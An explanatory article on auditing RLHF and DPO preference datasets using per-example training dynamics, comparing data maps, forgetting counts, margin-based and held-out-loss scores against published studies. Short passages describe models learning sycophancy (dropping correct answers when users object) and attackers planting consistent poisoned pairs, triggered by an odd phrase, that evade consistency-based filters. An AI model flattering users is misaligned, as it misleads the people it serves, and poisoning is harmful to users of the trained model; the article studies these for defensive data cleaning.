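# Auditing preference and reward datasets through per-example training dynamics

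## What is in a preference dataset, and how can an example in it be bad?

A preference dataset records judgments that developers use to adjust a language model after its main training. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses. A person or another model judges which response is better, and that response is marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs to make a model more helpful, safer or better at following instructions. This practice is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback often comes from a model.

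Some of the judgments are mistakes, some reward flattery, and an attacker may have planted others. Rereading every pair costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to find the bad ones. One proposal is to use training dynamics, the record of a model's predictions on each example over the course of training. A model fits some examples early, some late and some never, and these differences may help identify the bad examples.

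### One pair, from labeller to loss

Lambert gives a short example of a preference pair in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a description of the ocean, all in lowercase. The chosen response begins "the ocean covers most of our planet", and the rejected one begins with the same words but with a capital T. A line of code can check which response followed the instruction.

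Most pairs can't be checked this way. A labeller reads both responses and picks a point on a scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset built at NVIDIA, uses six points, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus an option to reject both. Other scales allow a tie. Developers then usually keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, discarding the strength of the preference. These labels are also only relative, because one response is marked as chosen even if both are correct or both are wrong, as Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*.

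The pair can enter training in two ways. In the older one, developers first train a reward model, which gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the difference between their scores is the margin:

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the margin into a probability σ(m) that the chosen response wins, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

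loss = −log σ(m)

Suppose the reward model scores the lowercase text 1.5 and the capitalised text −0.5. The margin is 2, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the label leaves the texts and their scores unchanged, but the margin becomes −2 and the loss 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(m), so the swapped pair's gradient is about seven times as large as the correct pair's (0.88 against 0.12). A wrong label therefore stands out most, and affects the model's update most, where the model would otherwise have been confidently right.

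After this step, developers use reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss, which Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, write out in full, is again −log σ(m), with a different margin:

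m = β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Here π is the probability that the language model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the update. Each of the two terms acts as a score, so researchers call the difference the implicit reward margin. If β is 0.5, and training has made the chosen response four times as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely, the margin is 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04, and the recorded label gets a probability of 0.74. At the first step π and π₀ are identical, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, and any later differences between pairs come from training. A positive margin means that training has raised the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but the model may still find the rejected response more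 likely.

### Who did the labelling

Much of the evidence on auditing human preference data comes from machine-labelled datasets. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them, and the largest recent human sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Researchers therefore test audit methods on a few public datasets, some old and some machine-labelled.

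| Dataset | Who labelled it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, also called HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers | 160,800 training pairs, 8,552 test pairs |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | Ratings of several responses to each of about 64,000 prompts |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Human annotators | 20,324 graded training responses, with 9,125 comparisons in a companion set |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 human annotators, three to five per pair | 40,476 pairs |
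| Arena | Visitors to a public website | Votes between two models' responses, ties allowed |
| Dolci Instruct DPO (2025) | A rule about model size for roughly half, GPT-4.1 for the rest | About 260,000 pairs |

Anthropic-HH remains the standard test bed for human labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a data-auditing study from Google, still uses it. In the original paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic did not screen workers by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so one worker's habit could affect thousands of pairs.

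UltraFeedback replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4, which rated responses one by one. Developers typically pair the top-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Wang and colleagues point out that labels made from these ratings can't be more accurate than GPT-4 is as a judge, which is 86.0% on a common benchmark. They also note that GPT-4 is known to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it.

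Dolci Instruct DPO goes a step further, labeling about 135,000 pairs without any person or model comparing the two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a rule that chooses the response from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejects the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rule produced 125,000 pairs, that GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and that 10,000 more are longer conversations whose final turns also came from a stronger and a weaker model. In the pairs that nobody compared, a label is wrong when the weaker model happened to write the better response, not when a crowdworker made a mistake.

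### Three faults, and one thing that is not a fault

A pair is mislabeled if a careful reviewer applying the same instructions would reverse its label. For example, a tired worker produces a mislabeled pair by clicking on the capitalised ocean text. Mistakes of this sort are close to random. They do not favour long responses over short ones, or polite over blunt, so they largely cancel out.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly swapped labels in four datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but they became less certain, with predicted probabilities closer to 0.5. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO on a small language model, using a larger reward model to provide the true labels. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered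 the trained model's win rate against the pre-DPO model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, training still improved the model. The three kinds of noise they tried did similar damage, but none favoured any feature of the text, so we can infer little from this result about labelling errors that consistently favour a particular feature.

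Mistakes that lean the same way are a different problem, because a model can learn them as a rule. Length is the best-documented case. *Olmo 3* reports that AI judges tend to prefer longer responses and that large models write longer ones, so both ways of labelling Dolci made the chosen response the longer one too often. Models trained on such pairs learn to be wordy along with whatever else the pairs teach. *Olmo 3*'s remedy was to drop pairs from the chat and multi-turn portions when the two responses differed by more than 100 tokens (word fragments), even though most of those pairs may have been labelled correctly.

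A sycophancy-rewarding label favours a response because it agrees with the user or flatters them, not because it is better. For example, a user might ask for comments on a business plan with an obvious flaw, and the labeller might prefer the response that praises the plan. The fault is systematic by definition, since every such label pushes the model in the same direction. It only partly overlaps with mislabeling. A careful reviewer would reverse the label if the instructions ask for the more useful response, but would keep it if they ask which response the user would enjoy more, and the model would then still learn to flatter. A model can also become sycophantic without flattering pairs. Blank and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO on Dolci, although they found no pair in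 the data that showed this behaviour.

A planted example is one that someone inserted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. An attacker might add pairs whose prompts contain a certain odd phrase and whose chosen response is the harmful one. The studies of random noise suggest that flipping labels at random has little effect until a very large share of them are flipped. An attacker who wants a particular behaviour needs the model to learn a rule, so the planted examples have to be consistent with one another.

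An audit based on how a model learns can miss faults that follow a rule. An isolated mistake conflicts with what the model learned from the other pairs, so its margin should stay low or turn negative. A fault that follows a rule is reinforced by every other pair with the same fault, so once the model has learned the rule, the margins on those pairs may look normal. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their own filtering method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The method assumes that clean examples are more consistent than noisy ones, and they note that an adversary can design examples that violate this assumption.

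Annotators can also disagree without any of these faults. In another of Lambert's examples, the sample annotator prefers an answer that adds some history and mentions the Eiffel Tower over the one-word answer "Paris". Many people would prefer the shorter answer, and neither choice is a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Some disagreement is about how to weigh one value against another. In the experiments of *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.53% on which was safer, but only 61.65% when they had to give a single overall judgment.

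Most datasets do not keep enough information to distinguish annotators who disagree from those who are careless. HelpSteer2 was released with averaged scores and no annotator identities, and *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how crowdworkers and experts differ, found that few datasets keep each annotator's label. Dataset makers who collected several labels per pair may also have removed disagreement before release. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the three annotations closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those were far apart, so the high agreement they report (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) partly reflects this filter. Whether pairs that record a minority preference show the same training dynamics as mislabeled pairs is a separate question.

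### How many labels are wrong?

Published noise rates for the common datasets range from about 1% to almost 50%, and the spread depends as much on the method as on the data. Pan and colleagues estimate 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF (safety data with both human and model labels), 3.58% for HelpSteer (the forerunner of HelpSteer2), 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for Anthropic-HH and 47.77% for SHP (preferences between Reddit replies). To get these figures, they ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions, and divided the number of flagged examples by the total, without anyone rereading the pairs.

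The two alarming figures are the most doubtful. The count for Anthropic-HH is 321,600 examples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so the classifier apparently looked at each response alone and guessed whether it was chosen or rejected. But a poor response can be chosen because the other one was worse. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using a model's internal activations were 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate when they judged a response in isolation than when they compared two. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings or severity levels for individual responses, whereas Anthropic-HH and SHP record comparisons, and this could explain a good part of the gap between the figures. Cleanlab also flags an example when a model disagrees with its label, so its flags are not independent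 evidence that such disagreements reveal errors.

An older, often repeated estimate is that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. Gao and colleagues compiled it from earlier papers, and only one of the results they collected concerns human labellers, a rate of 19–37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The others are rates at which AI judges and reward models disagree with the reference labels, such as 34.8% for reward models on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. These are rates of disagreement between two labellers, with every disagreement counted as an error by the same one.

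Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Under the same reading, the noise rate would be 37%, but only if the researchers were always right. If both groups erred independently at the same rate e, they would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, and a disagreement of 37% would put e near 25%. Even this estimate counts every difference of taste as an error.

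A direct check gives a lower number. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people examine 100 random pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. The reviewers judged 69 labels correct and 13 wrong, and called the other 18 pairs ties. The sample is small, and the 95% interval around 13% runs from roughly 8% to 21%. Still, this is the best guide of the three to the share of mislabeled pairs, because people read the two responses side by side and could say that neither was better. Nearly a fifth of the sample had no right label to restore, so whether a method seems right or wrong to flag such a pair depends on how the reviewer treats ties, in addition to any disagreement among reviewers.

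### The scores, and how to grade them

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. Recall is the share of bad examples that the method flags. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so random scores give an AUC of 0.5.

Precision depends heavily on how common the bad examples are, whereas AUC does not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the bad pairs and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. If 13% of the pairs are bad, 37% of its flags will be right. If only 4% are bad, 14% of the same detector's flags will be right. A precision figure therefore means little without the precision of flagging pairs at random for comparison, which equals the share of bad pairs in the data.

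Four families of score recur in the research on auditing:

- Data maps plot each example by its confidence and variability, the mean and standard deviation, across checkpoints, of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.
- Forgetting counts add up an example's forgetting events, the times when the model goes from predicting its label correctly to predicting it wrongly between two checks.
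- Difficulty scores rest on held-out loss, the loss on an example of a model that did not train on it.
- Influence scores estimate the effect of one training example on the loss over a chosen validation set, with positive values for harmful examples, and so they need a set of trusted pairs to start from.

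## What do data maps and forgetting counts record when a model learns preferences?

Data maps and forgetting counts come from classification, the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers devised both to describe how a neural network learns each training example, and noticed that examples with wrong labels tend to stand out. Learning preferences is much like classification with two categories, because the model predicts which of two responses the annotator preferred, so the formulas carry over almost unchanged. The training conditions differ more, since preference training is shorter and uses larger models.

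### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on four datasets of short texts. After each epoch (one full pass through the data) they noted the probability p that the model gave to each example's recorded label. Over E epochs, an example's confidence μ and variability s are:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

s = √{[(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E}

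Correctness, a coarser measure, is the share of the E epochs after which the model's top prediction matches the recorded label, so it can take only E + 1 values. All three measure agreement with the recorded label, whether or not that label is right.

A data map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Most examples fall in the top left corner, where the model consistently predicts the label correctly. Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy to learn. Hard-to-learn examples fall in the bottom left corner, where the model consistently gives the label a low probability. Ambiguous examples lie to the right, where the probability varies widely between epochs. The cloud of points curves because probabilities with mean μ can't have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)), so only examples with middling confidence can have high variability.

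To test whether hard-to-learn examples are mislabeled, the team flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. They chose examples from the easy-to-learn region to avoid flipping a wrong label back to the right one. When they retrained the model, its confidence fell on the flipped examples, and some also became more variable. A simple classifier using only confidence then separated flipped from clean examples perfectly on a balanced test set (F1 score 100%), while one using only variability scored 70%.

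Next they ran the confidence classifier on the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two authors relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels or the classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Mislabeled or ambiguous among flagged | Mislabeled or ambiguous among unflagged |
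|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The contrast is large, but these figures are not rates of wrong labels, because they include examples that the reviewers found too ambiguous to label. The samples were also small. The paper describes 50 examples from each group, although the classifier had flagged only 31 in WinoGrande. The perfect score came from flipping the labels of examples that were easy for the model, where a wrong label is easiest to detect.

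Hard-to-learn examples were also useful for training. A model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything and 85.6% for one trained on a random third. Training on the most ambiguous third gave the highest score, 87.6%. So the bottom left corner contains both wrong labels and correct labels that are useful for training, and you can't tell them apart by confidence alone.

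### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded only whether the model's prediction matched the label, and counted each change from right to wrong as a forgetting event. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a training batch, which gives a lower bound on the true count. They called an example unforgettable if the model learned it and never misclassified it afterwards. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, 31.3% of the examples were unforgettable in all five of their runs.

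They then changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The examples with changed labels were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. The same photographs had fewer forgetting events under their original labels.

Later results were much less favourable. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, mislabelled 10% of the images in five datasets and used AUC to score how well several measures identified them. The forgetting count scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.30 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. An AUC below 0.5 means that the mislabelled examples tended to have fewer forgetting events than the others. Maini and colleagues explain that networks often learn wrong labels very late, which leaves little time to forget them. The counting method probably also contributes, because Toneva and colleagues ranked examples that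 the model never learned as if it had forgotten them infinitely often. Maini and colleagues aimed to train until the network fitted every label, so few examples would have remained unlearned.

### Two preference pairs over four checkpoints

For a preference pair, the probability of the recorded label is σ(m), and the model predicts the label correctly when the margin m is positive, which puts the probability above 0.5. Suppose an auditor saves four checkpoints and finds these values for two pairs:

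| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded label | 0.62, 0.48, 0.71, 0.55 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.10, 0.19 |
| Confidence | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Variability | 0.085 | 0.034 |
| Correctness | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Forgetting events | 1 | 0 |

Pair A's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.48 between the first and second checkpoints, which counts as one forgetting event. It then recovers to 0.71 and stays above 0.5. Pair B has no forgetting events because the model never predicted its label correctly.

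A pair that the model predicts correctly at every checkpoint also has a count of zero. An auditor who sorts by the raw count would therefore put pair B among the cleanest pairs in the dataset, even though it is the more suspicious of the two. The rule that Toneva and colleagues used fixes this by treating a pair that the model never learned as forgotten infinitely often, which puts it at the top of the list. Reporting correctness beside the count also distinguishes the two pairs.

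When there are only two options, low confidence in one label means high confidence in the other. In a ten-category task, a probability of 0.14 might mean the model spreads its probability over several categories. For pair B, it means the model gives the opposite label a probability of 0.86. If the auditor swapped the label and the model's scores stayed the same, pair B would have a confidence of 0.86 and the same variability, and would move to the easy-to-learn corner.

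### Too few passes through the data

Developers usually train reward models, and language models under DPO, for one to three epochs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a study of noise in reward modelling, used two epochs for both. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained its reward models for longer, with five epochs on HelpSteer2.

Short training runs can record few forgetting events. With E checks, a pair can have at most E/2 events, rounded down, because each event requires a correct prediction followed by a wrong one. Three end-of-epoch checkpoints therefore allow at most one event, and correctness can take only four values. Checking each pair only when it comes up in a batch, as Toneva and colleagues did, gives one reading per epoch, so every pair would have a count of zero after a single epoch.

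Chance also matters more with two options. A model that guesses is right half the time, compared with a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10, and under DPO every pair starts at a probability of exactly 0.5. If a pair's probability stays near 0.5, the last few batches can push it across. This alone might explain Pair A's single forgetting event.

One remedy is to take checkpoints within an epoch. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) built data maps by running the model over all 60,000 training examples every half epoch. For preference data, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares the weights that a small network learns to give flipped and unflipped pairs at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 2,901 of DPO runs on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. These weights depend mostly on the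 implicit reward margin.

Checkpoints within the first epoch mix readings taken before the model has trained on a pair with readings taken after. If a pair comes up nine tenths of the way through, the readings at a quarter, a half and three quarters all come before the model trains on it. If a pair comes up early, almost all of its readings come afterwards, so its confidence will tend to be higher even if the two pairs are equally good. An auditor could repeat the run with the data in a different order and average the results, or use only the readings taken before training on each pair, which amounts to measuring held-out loss.

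### Wrong labels that the model memorises

More epochs would give more readings, but also more time for the model to memorise wrong labels. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard definition of memorisation as the probability that a model trained with an example predicts its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A wrong label should score high on this measure, since little else in the data supports it.

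Suppose training on pair B continues for two more checkpoints, and its probability jumps to 0.80 and then 0.95. Its confidence rises from 0.14 to 0.39, and its variability from 0.034 to 0.35. The longer run has moved the pair from the hard-to-learn corner into the ambiguous region, although its label is the same. Its forgetting count is still zero, but the rule for pairs that the model never learned no longer applies, so pair B is now unforgettable under Toneva and colleagues' definition.

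There is some evidence that reward models memorise in this way. Pan and colleagues describe reward models as prone to memorising the wrong patterns in noisy preferences. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models fit randomly flipped labels, and that their best performance falls as the share of flips rises. For an audit, it matters how soon this happens. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a training set and ranked the pairs by the loss of the finished reward model, which had about 3 billion parameters. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had flipped labels, compared with the 40% expected in a random selection. Most of the wrong labels in that experiment were therefore still among the high-loss pairs after training. Larger models may memorise faster, and the ranking used only the final model, so the experiment did not test whether earlier checkpoints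 would have helped.

According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences learns surface patterns, and its loss falls quickly to zero. A pair in the easy-to-learn corner can therefore have high confidence because its chosen response is longer, for example, rather than better.

### Pairs with no right label

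When the two responses are equally good, neither label is right, but standard DPO often moves the model's preference probability for such pairs away from 0.5. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trained translation models on clear preferences and tested them on unseen tied pairs. The models gave most of these pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. When the training data included ties, the average margin on tied pairs stayed below 0.4, compared with more than 2.3 on clear pairs.

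If the same happens during training, a tie can appear in either the hard-to-learn or the easy-to-learn corner, depending on which response the labeller happened to pick. This would affect many pairs in Anthropic-HH, where reviewers in Min and colleagues' study called 18 of 100 pairs ties.

A minority preference can look much like pair B. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) split test pairs by whether the chosen response expressed a majority or a minority view. During DPO training, margins grew on the majority pairs, but on the minority pairs they were negative and kept falling. A label that correctly records what some people prefer would have low confidence in such a run.

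### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, took the network's raw score for an example's recorded category at each epoch and subtracted the highest score among the other categories. They averaged this difference over the epochs to get the area under the margin. They stopped measuring at the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, about halfway through a normal run, because after that the network starts to memorise difficult and mislabeled examples.

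This measure suits preference pairs well. The recorded label has only one alternative, so the difference is the margin m, and the area under the margin is the mean margin over the checkpoints. It is 0.38 for pair A and −1.84 for pair B. Including pair B's two extra checkpoints raises its value to −0.51, which is negative, so the pair would still look suspicious after the model had memorised it.

The method for setting a cutoff is harder to transfer. Pleiss and colleagues relabeled some training images with an invented extra category. The network could learn these labels only by memorising them, so their margins indicated what to expect from mislabeled examples. The researchers counted any other example as mislabeled if its margin fell below the 99th percentile of this group. They invented a category because randomly assigning an existing one might correct an image that was already mislabeled.

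A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the only available substitute for an invented third category is to flip some labels on purpose. In Anthropic-HH, where reviewers found about 13% of labels wrong, about 13% of these flips would correct a mistake. The corrected pairs would have the highest margins in the flipped group, so the 99th-percentile cutoff would fall at the level of a confidently correct pair, and the method would flag a large part of the dataset. Flipping only pairs that are easy for the model, as Swayamdipta and colleagues did, or using a much lower percentile would reduce the problem.

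How much the method helps also depends on the pattern of the errors. When Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10 images a random category, removing the flagged examples lowered the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. When they instead moved 40% of the labels in each category to one particular other category, the error fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%, because the method missed many of the wrong labels. With 20% of labels moved in this way, removal still lowered the error from 23.7% to 10.3%. Flipped preferences are more like these errors than random ones, since a flip always leads to the same alternative. As the share of flips grows, the margins of correct and wrong pairs get closer. This may not matter much at the noise rates that a direct check suggests.

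### Second-split forgetting

Maini and colleagues took the opposite approach and used memorisation. They divided the training data into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it fitted every label, and then continued training on the second half alone. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never again predicts its label correctly.

The second half contains many examples similar to a mislabelled one, most of them with the right label, and training on these quickly reverses the memorised prediction. A rare but correct example has few similar examples in the second half, so the network forgets it slowly. The network tends not to forget examples that are merely complex. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the paper lists ten sentences that a small language model had forgotten by the third epoch, and all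 ten had wrong labels.

These are the AUCs from their test with 10% wrong labels, where confidence and correctness come from training on the first half:

| Image dataset | Forgetting count | Confidence | Correctness | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.865 |
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.912 | 0.931 |
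| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 |

In the paper's own figures, either confidence or correctness did slightly better than second-split forgetting on four of the five datasets, although the paper describes second-split forgetting as the best measure on all of them. The forgetting count clearly did worst, and an auditor who can do only one ordinary training run would do better to record confidence or correctness.

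To use second-split forgetting on preferences, an auditor would train a reward model on half the pairs, continue training on the other half, and record when the margin of each first-half pair turns negative and stays negative. Repeating this with the halves swapped would cover the whole dataset. The model would have to train for longer than usual to fit every label, and the learning rate would have to be high enough that the model forgets some pairs but low enough that it doesn't forget them all. The method also depends on the second half contradicting the wrong labels. A systematic labeling error, such as a preference for long responses, appears in both halves, so training on the second half would reinforce it.

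### Maps of preference data

Despite its title, *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) does not use training dynamics. Lee, Kim and colleagues built an "Alignment Data Map" of UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt. They also had GPT-4o answer each prompt, and used a text-embedding model to measure how similar each response was to GPT-4o's answer. The map's axes are the mean and spread of these similarities across the four responses. Calculating them requires neither preference labels nor training a model on the data.

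The map was divided into thirds, and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on each third, using DPO and a variant called SimPO. With the third that had high mean similarity and low spread, the smaller model averaged a win rate of 42.4% and the larger one 47.3%, compared with 40.4% and 46.9% with all the data. Random thirds gave 32.6% and 38.3%. The gain over the full dataset came mainly from SimPO. Under DPO, the selected third did worse than the full data in three of four comparisons.

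Lee and colleagues also used the similarities to look for bad labels. For each prompt, they computed the cosine similarity between the dataset's four ratings and the four similarity scores, then selected the 1% of prompts with the lowest agreement. They trained the larger model on this subset twice, once with the original labels and once with labels based on similarity to GPT-4o's answer.

| Training method and benchmark | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, new labels |
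|---|---|---|
| DPO, MT-Bench | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| DPO, Evol-Instruct | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| SimPO, MT-Bench | 30.9% | 28.1% |
| SimPO, Evol-Instruct | 22.7% | 23.9% |

The new labels helped in three cases and hurt in one, and the differences are small. MT-Bench has 80 questions of two turns each, so the 3.2-point gain corresponds to about five verdicts. GPT-4o was also the judge, and it may favour a model trained to prefer responses that resemble its own. The comparison does not involve human labels, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings.

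The agreement measure is also insensitive, because the cosine similarity between two lists of positive numbers is usually high. In the example that Lee and colleagues present as a likely annotation error, the only correct answer to a factual question is rated 2.75, below two wrong answers rated 3.25 and 3.0. Their formula still gives this prompt an agreement of about 0.67 out of 1.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a true data map of human preferences. They trained a reward model on about 17,000 dialogues from Anthropic-HH and recorded each pair's mean loss, the variance of its loss and its accuracy across epochs. Most pairs had a low mean loss. A second group had high loss and low accuracy, and a third had highly variable loss and nearly random predictions. Their examples from the high-loss group look like plain mistakes. In one, a user asks what they need for a new cat. The chosen response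 only asks what the user wants to know, while the rejected one gives advice. In the variable group, they found some pairs that people also have trouble telling apart.

They then trained reward models on different halves of the data, used each to tune a language model, and had GPT-4 compare the results against a common baseline. On helpfulness prompts, the language model tuned with the low-loss half won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the full dataset led to 32.0% wins and 25.0% losses. The high-loss half led to 20.3% wins and 30.0% losses, and the half with the most variable loss led to 25.3% wins and 47.4% losses. This looks like the reverse of Swayamdipta and colleagues' finding that the most ambiguous examples were the most useful.

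Part of the difference may come from using loss instead of probability. Loss is −log p, so it changes steeply when p is small. Pair A's probability varies more than pair B's (a standard deviation of 0.085 against 0.034), but its loss varies less (0.14 against 0.24). A group of pairs chosen for variable loss can therefore contain many that a data map would place in the hard-to-learn corner.

Zhang and colleagues did not count how many high-loss pairs were mislabeled, and the group they trained on was half of the dataset. If about 13% of the labels are wrong, a high-loss half containing every mislabeled pair would still be about three quarters correctly labeled pairs and ties.

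## Is a preference pair that is hard to learn a wrong label?

Most preference pairs that are hard to learn probably have correct labels, but wrong labels seem to be common among the very hardest. Flipping the labels of hard pairs did not help in one experiment but did in another. The two experiments used datasets of different quality and flipped different shares of the labels, which explains much of the conflict between their results.

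### Learned step and held-out loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure the difficulty of a preference pair under DPO in two ways. One is the pair's learned step, the earliest step after which its implicit reward margin stays above 0.4 for the rest of training. A margin of 0.4 gives the recorded label a probability of 0.60, slightly above the 0.50 needed to predict it correctly. They calculate the learned step only for pairs outside the training data, so it doesn't depend on when the model trains on a pair.

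Neither pair in the earlier four-checkpoint example would have a learned step. Pair A's probability reaches 0.71 but ends at 0.55, and pair B's never gets near 0.60. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish pairs where the model's probability for the label is near 0.5 from pairs where it is very low.

Finding the learned step takes a lot of compute because it means testing the model after every update. Held-out loss takes less. Gao, Li and colleagues split the dataset into two random halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and record each pair's loss under the model that did not train on it. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. Held-out loss also distinguishes the two example pairs. If their final probabilities came from models that had not trained on them, pair A's loss would be 0.60 and pair B's 1.66.

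To test whether difficulty is stable, the team tracked 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback while training four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model ten times, each time on a different sample of the training data. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs. The order was also similar from one model to another. Averaged over runs, learned step and held-out loss had a rank correlation of about 0.93 for each model.

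It is not surprising that the measures agree, since both come from the margins of similar models, and their agreement justifies using the one that takes less compute. The stable order shows that difficulty depends on the pair rather than on a particular run, but we can't infer from it whether the label is right. A wrong label is also the same in every run, and every model that learned from the other pairs would tend to prefer the response it marks as worse.

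### Evidence that hard pairs are mostly correct

Gao, Li and colleagues used held-out loss to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a collection of about 7,000 pairs known for its high quality. They trained four models on each dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. They measured each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the judge. Win rates fell when training reached the hard pairs. Training on only the easier 50% or 60%, in random order, worked about as well as the sorted order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. Their training method, Selective DPO, leaves these pairs out and raised win rates by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

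To test whether wrong labels explained the fall in win rate, the team flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the result. Its win rate still fell. Neither mixing random pairs into every batch nor changing the learning rate helped.

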